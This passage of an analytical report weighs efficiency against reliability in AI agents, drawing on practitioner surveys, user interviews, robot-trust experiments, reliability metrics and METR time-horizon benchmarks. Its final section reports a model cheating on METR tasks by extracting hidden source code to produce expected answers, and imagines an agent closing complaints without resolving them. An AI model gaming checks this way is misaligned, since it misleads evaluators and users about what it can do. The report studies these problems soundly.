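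Efficiency and reliability support each other here, as long as the company spends the money it saves on checking. It can just as easily keep the savings or use them to process more invoices with the same error rate.

### Dividing work among many agents

Efficiency was one of the original reasons for building multiagent systems. Researchers in the 1980s and 1990s pointed out that several agents can work at the same time without a central computer becoming a bottleneck. They added that this works only if the agents communicate sparingly, for example by exchanging conclusions instead of raw data.

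A simple model shows why. Suppose that n agents share a job evenly and each spends c minutes communicating with every other agent. The job takes

T = W / n + c × (n − 1)

minutes, where W is the time one agent would need alone. If W is 60 and c is 1, eight agents finish in 14.5 minutes, but twenty need 22 because they spend most of their time communicating. If shorter messages cut c to 0.1, twenty agents finish in just under five minutes.

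The same researchers listed reliability among the benefits of distribution. If one agent fails, another with the same abilities can take over, whereas the failure of a central computer can stop the whole system. Distribution was therefore meant to improve both efficiency and reliability, though spare agents don't help much when one cause disables them all.

Assigning jobs to agents more efficiently can also save a lot of travel. For example, a warehouse aisle might have robots at 0 and 25 metres and jobs at 15 and 45 metres. If the robot at 25 metres takes the job nearest to it, it travels 10 metres and the other robot travels 45, a total of 55. If it takes the further job instead, the total is 20 + 15 = 35 metres. Even if better allocation saved only two metres per pair of jobs on average, a warehouse with 100,000 jobs a day would save 100 kilometres of driving each day, along with the electricity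 and wear.

Less driving probably means fewer breakdowns, so reducing it can also improve reliability. Efficiency conflicts with reliability when a company uses better allocation to buy fewer robots. If 200 robots can do all the work, a warehouse that owns 300 can lose dozens without slowing down, while one that owns exactly 200 loses output with every breakdown.

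## What users and operators ask for

A clinic often needs an insurer's approval before treating a patient, and it might buy an AI agent to prepare the requests. The manager who pays for the agent, the nurse who checks its work and the patient who waits for the answer may want quite different things from it. The engineers who build such agents see only part of what these people want. Evidence on whether people put reliability, recovery and a good fit with their work ahead of efficiency usually comes from just one of these groups, so it matters which group was asked.

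Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report when asked, from revealed preferences, which are inferred from their choices. The two can differ, since a manager may say that accuracy comes first and then buy the cheapest agent. Choices can mislead too. A nurse may use the agent every day only because the manager insists on it.

### What builders of AI agents report

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with the teams behind 20 agents, including one that helps clinicians obtain insurance approvals, and a survey of 306 practitioners, both conducted between April and November 2025. Its main survey results come from 86 responses about agents in production or pilot use. Every question was optional, so the number of answers varies by question.

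| Question | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Why build the agent? | 66 | 80% to increase productivity, 72% to reduce hours of human work, 12% to reduce risk |
| How slow may a response be? | 53 | 66% accept minutes or longer, and 17% have no set limit |
| How many steps may it take before a person intervenes? | 60 | 68% allow at most ten, and 47% fewer than five |
| How do you check its outputs? | 31 | 74% use human reviewers, and 52% use a language model as a judge |
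| Which kind of challenge is hardest? | 29 | 38% say core technical performance |

Most of these teams want an agent to make them more efficient. Few set out to reduce risk, perhaps partly because that is harder to measure. A team can show within weeks that a job takes less time, but it needs much longer to show that fewer things go wrong.

The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed tolerated slow responses, saying that an agent taking several minutes was still more than ten times faster than giving the job to a person. If a nurse would need an hour to prepare an approval request, it hardly matters whether the agent takes one minute or five. Teams also worried little about the price of the most powerful models, because it was negligible next to the pay of doctors or senior engineers. They cared much more about saving hours of human work than about the machine's own speed or cost. This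 supports a narrower version of the claim that efficiency matters less, in which people will accept a slower machine as long as it still saves them time.

Five of the 20 agents had to respond in real time. The teams building voice agents named delay as their biggest problem, since callers expect answers at the pace of conversation. In the survey, about 15% of respondents said delays were blocking deployment, while 59% said their agent was slower than they would like but fast enough to use.

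Pan and colleagues conclude that reliability is the top development challenge. The survey figure they give for this is weak evidence. Only 29 people ranked the challenges, and 11 of them put core technical performance first. Even if those 29 were a random sample, the margin of error would be

0.38 ± 1.96 × √(0.38 × 0.62 / 29) ≈ 0.38 ± 0.18

so the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 56%. The category also bundles reliability with robustness, scalability, response times and the use of computing resources. A team whose agent was too slow would have chosen the same answer as a team whose agent made mistakes. And people were ranking what they found difficult, which may not be what they value most. A team could struggle with reliability for months and still prefer a faster agent to a more reliable one.

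The interviews are better evidence that reliability matters, because they describe what teams gave up for it. Sixteen of the 20 agents follow a workflow that engineers set in advance. The insurance agent always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks, and it has freedom only within each step. Another agent investigates faults in live computer systems but may only read data and write reports, so engineers make any changes. Pan and colleagues conclude that organisations deliberately trade capability for control.

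The limits on steps are harder to interpret. The teams said they set them partly because the problems were difficult and the agents' plans unpredictable, but also to reduce delay, so a limit of ten steps may exist partly to keep an agent fast.

In five of the 20 cases, connecting an agent to older systems, with their security and compliance rules, limited what it could do or where the team could use it. About half of the agents in the survey serve the company's own employees. Several teams chose to start with employees because mistakes do less harm inside the company and someone who can correct them is usually nearby.

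As with the invoices, an agent whose work needs a full check still saves time if checking is much quicker than doing the job by hand. This helps explain why agents reach production while reliability remains a serious problem. If a nurse needs 50 minutes to prepare an approval request and 10 minutes to check one, the agent saves her time as long as she has to redo fewer than 80% of its requests. Few clinics would accept an agent anywhere near that bad, but when an agent saves a lot of human time, staff can spend much of it on checking and still come out ahead. The nurse's checking makes up for the agent's unreliability as long as she catches its mistakes.

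The survey respondents were mostly software and machine-learning engineers, so they reported users' wishes second-hand. Many came through the researchers' professional networks or events connected with the University of California, Berkeley, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. The main results also cover only agents that had reached at least a pilot, so they would not include a clinic that tried an agent and rejected it because of its mistakes or price. Pan and colleagues present the findings as evidence of how practitioners work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

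### What users of AI hope for and worry about

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, is based on interviews with 80,508 users of the company's chatbot, Claude, from 159 countries. A version of Claude conducted the interviews during one week in December 2025. Claude also sorted the answers into categories, and one person could raise several concerns.

Rabanser and colleagues cite the study's finding that unreliability was the most common concern. It came up in 26.7% of interviews, ahead of jobs and the economy (22.3%) and the loss of human autonomy (21.9%). The category includes false or invented answers and the work of checking them. But people raised 2.3 concerns on average, and for many who mentioned unreliability, it was not the main one. Worry about jobs and the economy was the best predictor of how people felt about AI overall. Unreliability may be a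 common nuisance that does less than the threat to jobs to turn people against AI.

The question's wording also matters. The interviewer asked whether AI could develop in ways that would conflict with the person's hopes or values. This question invites thoughts about society as much as complaints about a product, and answering it didn't require choosing between a faster assistant and a more accurate one.

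However, half of all respondents talked about saving time, the most commonly mentioned benefit. When the interviewer asked what they would want from AI if they could wave a magic wand, 19% mainly wanted to do better work by handing over routine tasks, and another 11% wanted more time for family, friends and leisure. Many people first talked about productivity, then about life outside work when the interviewer asked why productivity mattered to them. One office worker in Colombia was pleased to have cooked with their mother instead of finishing tasks.

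For a user who wants to get home earlier, efficiency is a means to that end, and an employer can easily take the benefit away. If a clinic nurse saves two hours a day and her manager fills them with extra requests, the clinic becomes more efficient but she gets home no earlier. About 18% of respondents described illusory productivity gains, either because checking used up the time saved or because expectations at work rose.

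Anthropic also counted how often people raised certain benefits and harms anywhere in the interview. For learning, emotional support, saving time and economic opportunity, more people mentioned the benefit than the corresponding harm. Decision-making was the exception. About 22% said AI helped them make better decisions or that they hoped it would, while 37% said its unreliability got in the way. The 37% is higher than the earlier 26.7% because it covers the whole interview. Of those who complained of unreliability, 79% had experienced it themselves.

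Nearly half of the lawyers had run into unreliable answers, yet lawyers were still using AI and reported the highest rates of actual benefit to their decisions. Perhaps this is because a lawyer can look up a doubtful citation before relying on it. Their behaviour suggests that unreliability often changes how people use a system without making them abandon it.

An obvious weakness of this inference is that the study didn't include people who had abandoned AI. Every participant had a Claude account and had volunteered to be interviewed by a chatbot. Anthropic acknowledges that these were active users who already found AI valuable, and that asking about hopes first may have made the answers more positive. Anthropic also sells the product that conducted the interviews and classified the results.

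In 2026, Anthropic also surveyed the broader American public. Only 15% said they trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. Americans were eager for the benefits of AI but afraid of disruption, and they wanted the companies to be accountable. This public includes the patient waiting for the clinic's approval request, even if they have never used a chatbot. A faster or more accurate agent might help that patient, but it wouldn't give them anyone to complain to when a request went wrong.

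### What customers wanted from agents in 2006

Companies were buying software agents long before language models existed. *Crossing the Agent Technology Chasm* (Munroe, Miller and colleagues, 2006) describes nine projects, including systems for a maker of cardboard boxes, an oil shipping business, insurers and the UK Ministry of Defence. The "chasm" is the gap between enthusiasts, who try a new technology because it excites them, and the larger group of customers who first want to know its costs and benefits.

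Most of the buyers wanted efficiency. Sellers did best with companies that were under competitive pressure and wanted to streamline their work and cut costs. Sales suffered when the savings were hard to see. The Dutch company Almende had built a system called ASK that connected callers with the right person by phone, text or email. Almende had to spend a lot of time on its sales pitch, because customers couldn't see straight away what ASK would add, and adopting it meant reorganising how their whole company communicated.

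In at least one case, the buyer's requirements included reliability. For the US Navy, Rockwell Automation built a scaled-down pilot of a system that sends chilled water to a ship's radar, communications and combat equipment, which shuts down if it overheats. The requirements included a smaller crew and cheaper off-the-shelf parts, but also control that adapts to changing conditions and equipment that keeps running after damage, with no single point whose failure would stop everything. Reliability was a goal in its own right here, alongside efficiency, because a warship needs its radar most just after it has been hit.

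Fear of losing control slowed adoption elsewhere. Munroe and colleagues report that when Almende stressed how autonomous its agents were, clients worried that the system would act unpredictably. Almende's agents were fairly simple, which helped calm those fears. Whitestein, which sold software for planning transport routes, found that too much talk of agents made clients suspect the product was experimental.

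Customers also worried about the security of their data and the stability of their existing systems, so they used the simulation and planning agents only to advise people, not to control operations. One insurer allowed agents to exchange information about claims, but its own IT department wrote the software that the agents used to request information from its records. This kept the agents from accessing the records directly and left the insurer in control of its systems.

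The people who used the software had needs that their managers might not have mentioned. Experienced schedulers needed to use an agent daily for a while before they would rely on its recommendations for critical decisions. Some customers wanted screens like those of the transport software they already used. At the box maker SCA Packaging, plant operators who knew how a customer's orders tended to fluctuate sometimes changed the delivery date without telling management. As a result, the simulation's stock levels didn't match the real ones. Developers who relied only on the official procedures would have missed these changes.

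Rockwell's team, by contrast, warned against following a customer's initial requirements too closely, because agents might get the same result with better performance if they didn't have to copy existing procedures. Both lessons can be right, since developers need to know that operators move delivery dates but may still find a better way to set them.

Like the survey of AI agents, these case studies rely on suppliers to describe what customers wanted. Munroe and colleagues, who wrote the case studies partly to encourage adoption, interviewed experts from the companies that built the systems. Some suppliers nevertheless admitted that the autonomy they were selling put customers off.

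### How people react when a robot fails

Experiments can record what people do after a failure as well as what they say about it. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) had participants operate a real robot on a slalom course, either leaving the steering to the robot or sharing control with it. Participants also had a second task, and the researchers set the workload high enough that people needed the autonomous mode to finish in time. At certain places the robot became less reliable and took wrong turns. After each wrong turn, participants heard the total so far and the penalty.

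Desai and colleagues found that these drops in reliability affected people's trust, their judgement of their own performance, and when and how often they switched modes. In *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues analysed the same data and counted 181 switches when reliability dropped in the middle of a run, against 125 when it dropped early. On average, people took about twice as long to leave the autonomous mode after a drop in the middle. But when a warning seemed to prompt the switch, they were slowest after an early drop. Only 39 of 400 switches followed a warning, so this second pattern is based on very little data.

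People's reported trust also didn't match their behavior. Among participants who switched after warnings, those who had accumulated more warnings reported less trust in the robot (a correlation of −0.40) but spent more of the run in autonomous mode (+0.42). Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that when a system keeps failing, people can't tell the robot's mistakes from their own and settle for the easier way of controlling it. The cause may also run the other way, since leaving the robot in charge for longer gave it more chances to take a wrong turn. Either way, a manager who looked only at how much people used the autonomous mode could easily conclude that they trusted the robot when they were using it because of their workload.

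Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) point out in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* that asking people about their trust at the end of a run hides changes during it, and that people may give too much weight to how the run began or ended. The researchers therefore measured trust while the robot was moving. Yanco, one of the researchers, reports in the slides *Designing Robots for Humans* that early drops in reliability damaged trust differently from middle or late ones.

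The same experiment tested whether it helps to give operators feedback on how confident the robot is. Trust stayed the same, but people made better decisions about when to take control, a benefit that a questionnaire about trust would have missed. They also switched modes more often and had a higher workload, so Yanco recommends giving feedback only when the robot is failing.

More recent work has looked at whether trust comes back. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 people videos of a robot arm meant to put a plastic water bottle in the trash. Before each video, participants bet $2 of their pay on either the robot or a coin toss, and rated their confidence in the bet. The researchers combined the bet and the rating into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot). The table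 gives the average change in that score after the first video, which showed the robot failing, failing and then correcting the failure, or succeeding outright.

| What the robot did first | Failure only | Failure, then success |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle without gripping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Froze for 15 seconds | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Threw away a stapler | −0.67 | +0.61 |
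| Threw away a reusable thermos | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| Made no mistake | – | +1.31 |

Recovery made a large difference. When the robot failed and then completed the task in the same video, Violette and colleagues found no evidence that people rated it differently from a robot that had succeeded at once. Everyone then watched two more successes, after which they again saw the robot as reliable, whichever failure they had watched.

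The differences between kinds of failure are less certain, because each group had only about 30 people and the result narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for strong evidence. People lost the most confidence in the robot that fumbled or froze, and almost none in the one that smoothly threw away a thermos by mistake. Of those who saw the thermos go into the trash, 42% thought the robot had succeeded. If the differences are real, a company that improved its robot by watching how users reacted might end up with one that looked competent but did the wrong job.

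The bets also set a low bar. It makes sense to back the robot over a coin whenever it seems more likely than not to succeed. One simple rule for estimating that chance from a short record is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

where s is the number of successes and n is the number of attempts. After one failure the estimate is 1/3, so the coin is the better bet. After a failure and two successes it is 3/5, so the robot is. But nobody would let a robot with a 60% chance of success carry medicines. The experiment shows that confidence recovers quickly from a single failure when $2 is at stake, and people may be much less forgiving when a mistake could hurt someone.

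Many experiments have looked at single failures, but machines often fail repeatedly (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026, *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*). In an experiment led by Connor Esterwood of the University of Michigan, 240 people worked with a robot that sometimes made mistakes (World Economic Forum, 2023). After a mistake, the robot apologised, denied it, explained it or promised to do better. By the third mistake, none of these responses fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy.

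This doesn't contradict the betting experiment. Esterwood's robot responded to repeated mistakes with words, while Violette's robot made one mistake and then did the job properly. The two studies also measured different things, so they can't show that success works better than an apology. But it would be reasonable for people to respond better to success, because an apology, unlike a success, usually isn't evidence about how the next attempt will go.

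### Efficiency as the goal and reliability as the condition

For most buyers, the evidence fits the idea that efficiency is the goal and reliability is a condition for adoption. Such a buyer would choose the system that

maximises S, subject to R ≥ r

where S is the time or money the system saves, R is its reliability and r is the lowest reliability the buyer will accept. The claim that users care more about reliability than efficiency is stronger. It implies that even above r, people would give up substantial savings to make a system more reliable still.

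A researcher could test this by offering clinic managers a choice between two agents. One saves 40 hours a month and gets 3% of approval requests wrong, and the other saves 30 hours and gets 1% wrong. Varying the numbers would show how many hours a manager would give up to avoid a mistake. None of these surveys and experiments measured such a trade-off, so they don't prove the stronger claim.

The minimum reliability, r, rises with how much the buyer delegates, as Rabanser and colleagues argue. Buyers in 2006 often accepted agents as advisers but refused to let them control operations. Builders in 2025 limited what their agents could do and kept people in the process. The technology had changed almost completely, yet customers and builders dealt with unreliability in much the same way. Reliability seems to determine how much autonomy people give a system more than whether they adopt one.

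Adoption can also require speed, as it did for the voice agents, and compatibility, as it did for the agents that had to work with older systems.

Operators may set r higher than buyers do, because operators do the checking. The nurse sees how long she spends looking for mistakes. If the clinic's manager counts only how many more requests go out each week, the agent can look like a success even when most of the gain comes from the nurse working in the evenings. Patients have even less influence. They can't choose the agent or decide how many of its requests the nurse reviews, although a mistaken request could delay their treatment by weeks.

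## Whether more capable systems are more reliable

Suppose an airline wants an AI agent to change bookings and pay refunds, but this year's agents are less reliable than it requires. The airline could pay engineers to make an agent more reliable, or it could wait for next year's model. If models become more reliable as they become more capable, waiting is cheaper, and reliability doesn't need to be a separate priority.

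Waiting for more capable models would help with some kinds of failure more than others. Newer models fail less often on tasks of a given length, but they have improved much less at getting the same result every time, and some fail in ways earlier models didn't.

### Success once and success every time

Repeated runs of the same task allow two measures besides the average success rate:

chance that all k runs succeed = pᵏ

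chance that at least one run succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

where p is the chance of success on a single run and k is the number of runs. At p = 0.9, eight runs all succeed only 43% of the time, while at least one success is almost certain (the chance of eight failures is one in 100 million). A mathematician who can check proofs by computer needs only one good attempt in eight. If eight passengers make the same refund claim, all eight need the right answer.

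The 43% figure assumes that the agent has a 90% chance of completing each task. If it instead always completed the same 90% of tasks and always failed the rest, all eight runs would succeed on 90% of tasks, and rerunning the failed tasks would not help. Real agents fall between these two cases. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports results for an agent built on GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

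### The twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of whether reliability has kept up with capability. They looked at how industries such as aviation and nuclear power judge reliability, found four recurring dimensions, and turned these into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
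| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² across tasks | Succeeding 90% of the time on every task scores 0.64 |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between two runs' mixes of actions | Two runs that use the same actions equally often score 1 |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the edits needed to turn one run into another, divided by the length of the longer run | Swapping the first two of three steps takes two edits and scores 0.33 |
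| Consistency | Resources | exp(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation of the cost divided by its mean | A mean cost of $2 with a standard deviation of $1 scores 0.61 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy (at most 1) | A fall from 80% to 72% scores 0.9 |
| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio when data formats or tool interfaces change | The booking system starts writing dates differently |
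| Robustness | Prompt | The same ratio when the request has new wording | "End my plan" replaces "cancel my subscription" |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and success rate | Claiming 90% and succeeding 70% of the time scores 0.8 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence | Ranking three pairs in four correctly scores 0.75 |
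| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is confidence and y is 1 for success or 0 for failure | A failure at 90% confidence scores 0.19, and a success scores 0.99 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule | Skipping one identity check in 20 tasks scores 0.95 |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of violations, with low counting as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1 | One low and one high violation score 0.375 |

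The overall score is the simple average of consistency, predictability and robustness, and excludes safety. Consistency is the average of three parts (outcomes, actions and resources), so outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the overall score, the same share as consistency in the amount of computation used.

### Results for 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of its original 50 airline tasks, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys.

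Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the researchers set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero. They also reworded each task five ways, changed the format of data and tools, and injected tool faults with a probability of 0.2. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence, and a language model then checked the record for broken rules.

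Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The results differed a good deal between dimensions:

- **Consistency:** Outcome consistency was low for every model, and agents often failed at tasks they had solved on another run. They chose similar actions each time but varied the order. Costs also varied widely, especially on GAIA.
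- **Robustness:** Most models came close to the maximum score when tools failed or formats changed. They differed much more in how well they coped with rewording, where the newest models made modest gains.
- **Predictability:** Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.
- **Safety:** The newest models broke far fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

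Given these results, a new model at the airline would probably handle a database timeout and follow most of the rules. But it might still pay a refund on Monday and refuse an identical claim on Tuesday, and its confidence score might not help staff tell which decision was wrong.

Some of the apparent unreliability came from errors in the benchmark. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped the 24 faulty airline tasks, predictability and safety improved for almost every agent, because an agent that is rightly confident looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency and robustness did not generally improve.

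The small number of tasks and runs also limits what the scores can show. With 26 tasks, always succeeding on one more raises accuracy by nearly four percentage points. Five runs also make agents look more consistent than they are. The expected score for a task is

(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p) / K

where K is the number of runs. An agent that succeeds half the time deserves a 0 but gets 0.2 on average over five runs, because five coin tosses never split evenly. At p = 0.9 the expected score is 0.71 instead of 0.64.

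Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, that they tried only one way of connecting the models to tools on each benchmark, and that the language model that judged safety can make mistakes. They add that agents may need a higher temperature to reach their best accuracy, in which case the results overestimate how consistent the agents would be in use.

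### How a better agent can get a worse score

Rabanser and colleagues wanted to separate reliability from capability, so they defined outcome consistency in a way that gives an agent that always fails a score of 1. This makes their main result harder to interpret.

Suppose the airline's old agent always handles half its cases correctly and always fails on the other half. The new agent also handles the first half correctly every time, and it succeeds 70% of the time on the second.

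| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 50% | 85% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.58 |
| Cases in which eight runs all succeed | 50% | 53% |

The new agent is at least as good on every case, but its consistency score is much lower. The manager loses nothing by switching, as long as staff still know which half of the cases to handle themselves. The share of cases in which all eight runs succeed is a better guide here, because it can't fall unless the agent gets worse on some case.

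Other metrics can also give perfect scores to agents that usually fail. An agent that always fails and always reports zero confidence gets a perfect Brier score. An agent that gets 20% of cases right both with and without tool faults gets a perfect score for robustness to those faults. Agents can therefore become more useful on every task while their reliability scores stay flat.

This also suggests another explanation for one of the study's more surprising results, that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so their runs vary more. Smaller models may also fail at the same hard tasks every time. Comparing the share of tasks on which all five runs succeeded would help separate the two explanations.

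The objection doesn't invalidate the whole study. Consistent failure doesn't improve an agent's discrimination score, and discrimination got worse on GAIA in some of the newest models. Sensitivity to rewording is a real defect in an agent that deals with the public. Whatever the average score means, an agent that solves a task on one run and fails it on the next is hard to leave unattended.

In reply to the argument that sufficiently capable models will be reliable, Rabanser and colleagues agree that a model that never fails is also perfectly consistent. But they point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, so two models with the same accuracy can still differ in consistency.

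The maximum size of that difference shrinks as accuracy rises. If a is the average success rate, outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)². At 50% accuracy it can be anything from 0 to 1, but at 90% it is at least 0.64, and at 99% at least 0.96. Greater capability therefore guarantees consistent outcomes only when agents hardly ever fail.

Rabanser and colleagues expect models to stay well short of this point because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. That is a good reply for comparing the newest models on the hardest tasks, but it is less convincing for the airline, because refund claims don't get harder every year. For a job that stays the same, better models could eventually make separate work on reliability unnecessary.

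They also consider the objection that reliability in their sense isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that offered the same ideas every time would be consistent but not very useful. They answer that people can leave out or reweight the metrics that don't suit their purpose. For example, an airline might ignore the order in which its agent looks things up but care a great deal about whether two identical claims get the same answer.

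### Longer tasks at a fixed success rate

METR instead measures progress by having people and AI agents attempt the same tasks, mostly in software, and fitting a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time a skilled person needs. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in that human time, at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Both horizons measure task difficulty rather than how long the agent works, and agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

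Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both horizons for models released up to April 2026:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
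| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

Anthropic's models improved at both levels between November and April, by a factor of about 3.6 at 50% and 3.8 at 80%. METR also finds that the two trends are very similar over the longer run. This is good evidence that capability brings a kind of reliability with it, and the fitted curve makes it possible to estimate how much:

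P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

where P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The two horizons determine b, because at the 80% horizon (t / h)ᵇ must equal 1/4. This gives about 0.77 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.80 for Mythos Preview. On a task that takes a person one hour, the estimated success rate rises from 77% to 91%. Failures fell by more than half in five months, on tasks that had not become any harder.

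However, people tend to give better agents longer tasks. A company that moved from one-hour tasks to three-hour tasks when it switched to Mythos Preview would still see about one in five fail, and each failure would waste more work. This kind of progress makes agents more reliable at a fixed job, but leaves them roughly as unreliable as before on tasks near the limit of their ability.

An 80% success rate is also far too low for most unattended work. On the same curve, Mythos Preview's 90% horizon is just over an hour and its 99% horizon is about three and a half minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result. But METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. If the 99% horizon doubled every 129 days, as Metavert reports for the 50% horizon, it would grow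 from three and a half minutes to an hour in about a year and a half.

That projection depends heavily on the shape of the curve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. If that is right, success rates barely change over that range, and an agent's 99% horizon could be well below three and a half minutes or well above it.

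The horizons are uncertain too. The 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview's 80% horizon runs from 1.6 to 6.7 hours. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested different assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The speed of progress is therefore better established than the length of task any one model can handle.

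METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

### Results from real work

METR's original tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score them, but paid work is usually messier. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent then met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

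This is a large gain in about a year. For a client it is partly a gain in reliability, because a commission that would almost certainly have failed before now has a reasonable chance of success. But the index doesn't measure whether the same projects would succeed again. If Fable 5.2 attempted every project twice, the share that succeeded both times could be anywhere from 17% to 41%. At 41%, the same projects would succeed each time, so the client could learn which kinds to hand over. The client couldn't do this at 17%, because every project would be equally likely to fail.

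OpenAI's records of its own researchers' work show slower progress. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the company's estimates of how often agents completed delegated research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The researchers changed what they delegated over this period, so they may have become better at choosing suitable tasks.

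The averages cover very different kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks related to running models. An agent that did equal numbers of both would succeed about half the time, which describes neither job. A manager who knew both rates could delegate the checks to agents and keep the coding for people.

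Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations from METR's benchmark badly overstate what agents can do in practice. One such extrapolation puts the 80% horizon of the best models at 26.7 hours as of 1 September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the figure inside OpenAI and 177 times the figure inside Google, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

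Part of the gap may come from the tasks. Researchers sometimes delegate tasks that are badly specified or impossible, and if one in five were like that, no agent could score above 80%, however capable it was. METR's follow-up work supports Naam's more general point, since agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

If Naam's figures are right, they also weaken the airline's case for waiting. By those figures, the success rate inside OpenAI falls only from 80% to 46% as tasks lengthen from 12 minutes to about three hours. If so, a task's length is a poor guide to whether it will fail, and a manager can't make an agent dependable just by giving it short tasks.

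Recent models still struggle with work that requires judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that top Epoch's index of capabilities, met the standard it expects of an employee.

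All of these results for newer models measure how often, or how well, agents do a job, not whether an agent that succeeds once will succeed on the same job again. Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency, but the newest models they tested were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the finding may not hold for Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Failures that average scores miss

An average success rate depends on what the scorer counts as success. METR (2026) ran into this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's 50% horizon depends almost entirely on how to treat such runs:

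- 11.3 hours if they count as failures
- 71 hours if METR leaves them out
- more than 270 hours if they count as successes

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. The problem affects more than one model. Metavert cites an earlier METR report in which reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. An airline that scored its agent by the number of closed complaints could have the same problem if the agent learned to close complaints without resolving them.

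Cheating of this kind can raise a model's score, which makes it look both more capable and more reliable. Pan and colleagues, in their paper on reliability engineering, want to define failure to include unacceptable processes as well as wrong results. They would count unauthorised actions and privacy breaches as failures even when the agent completes the task.

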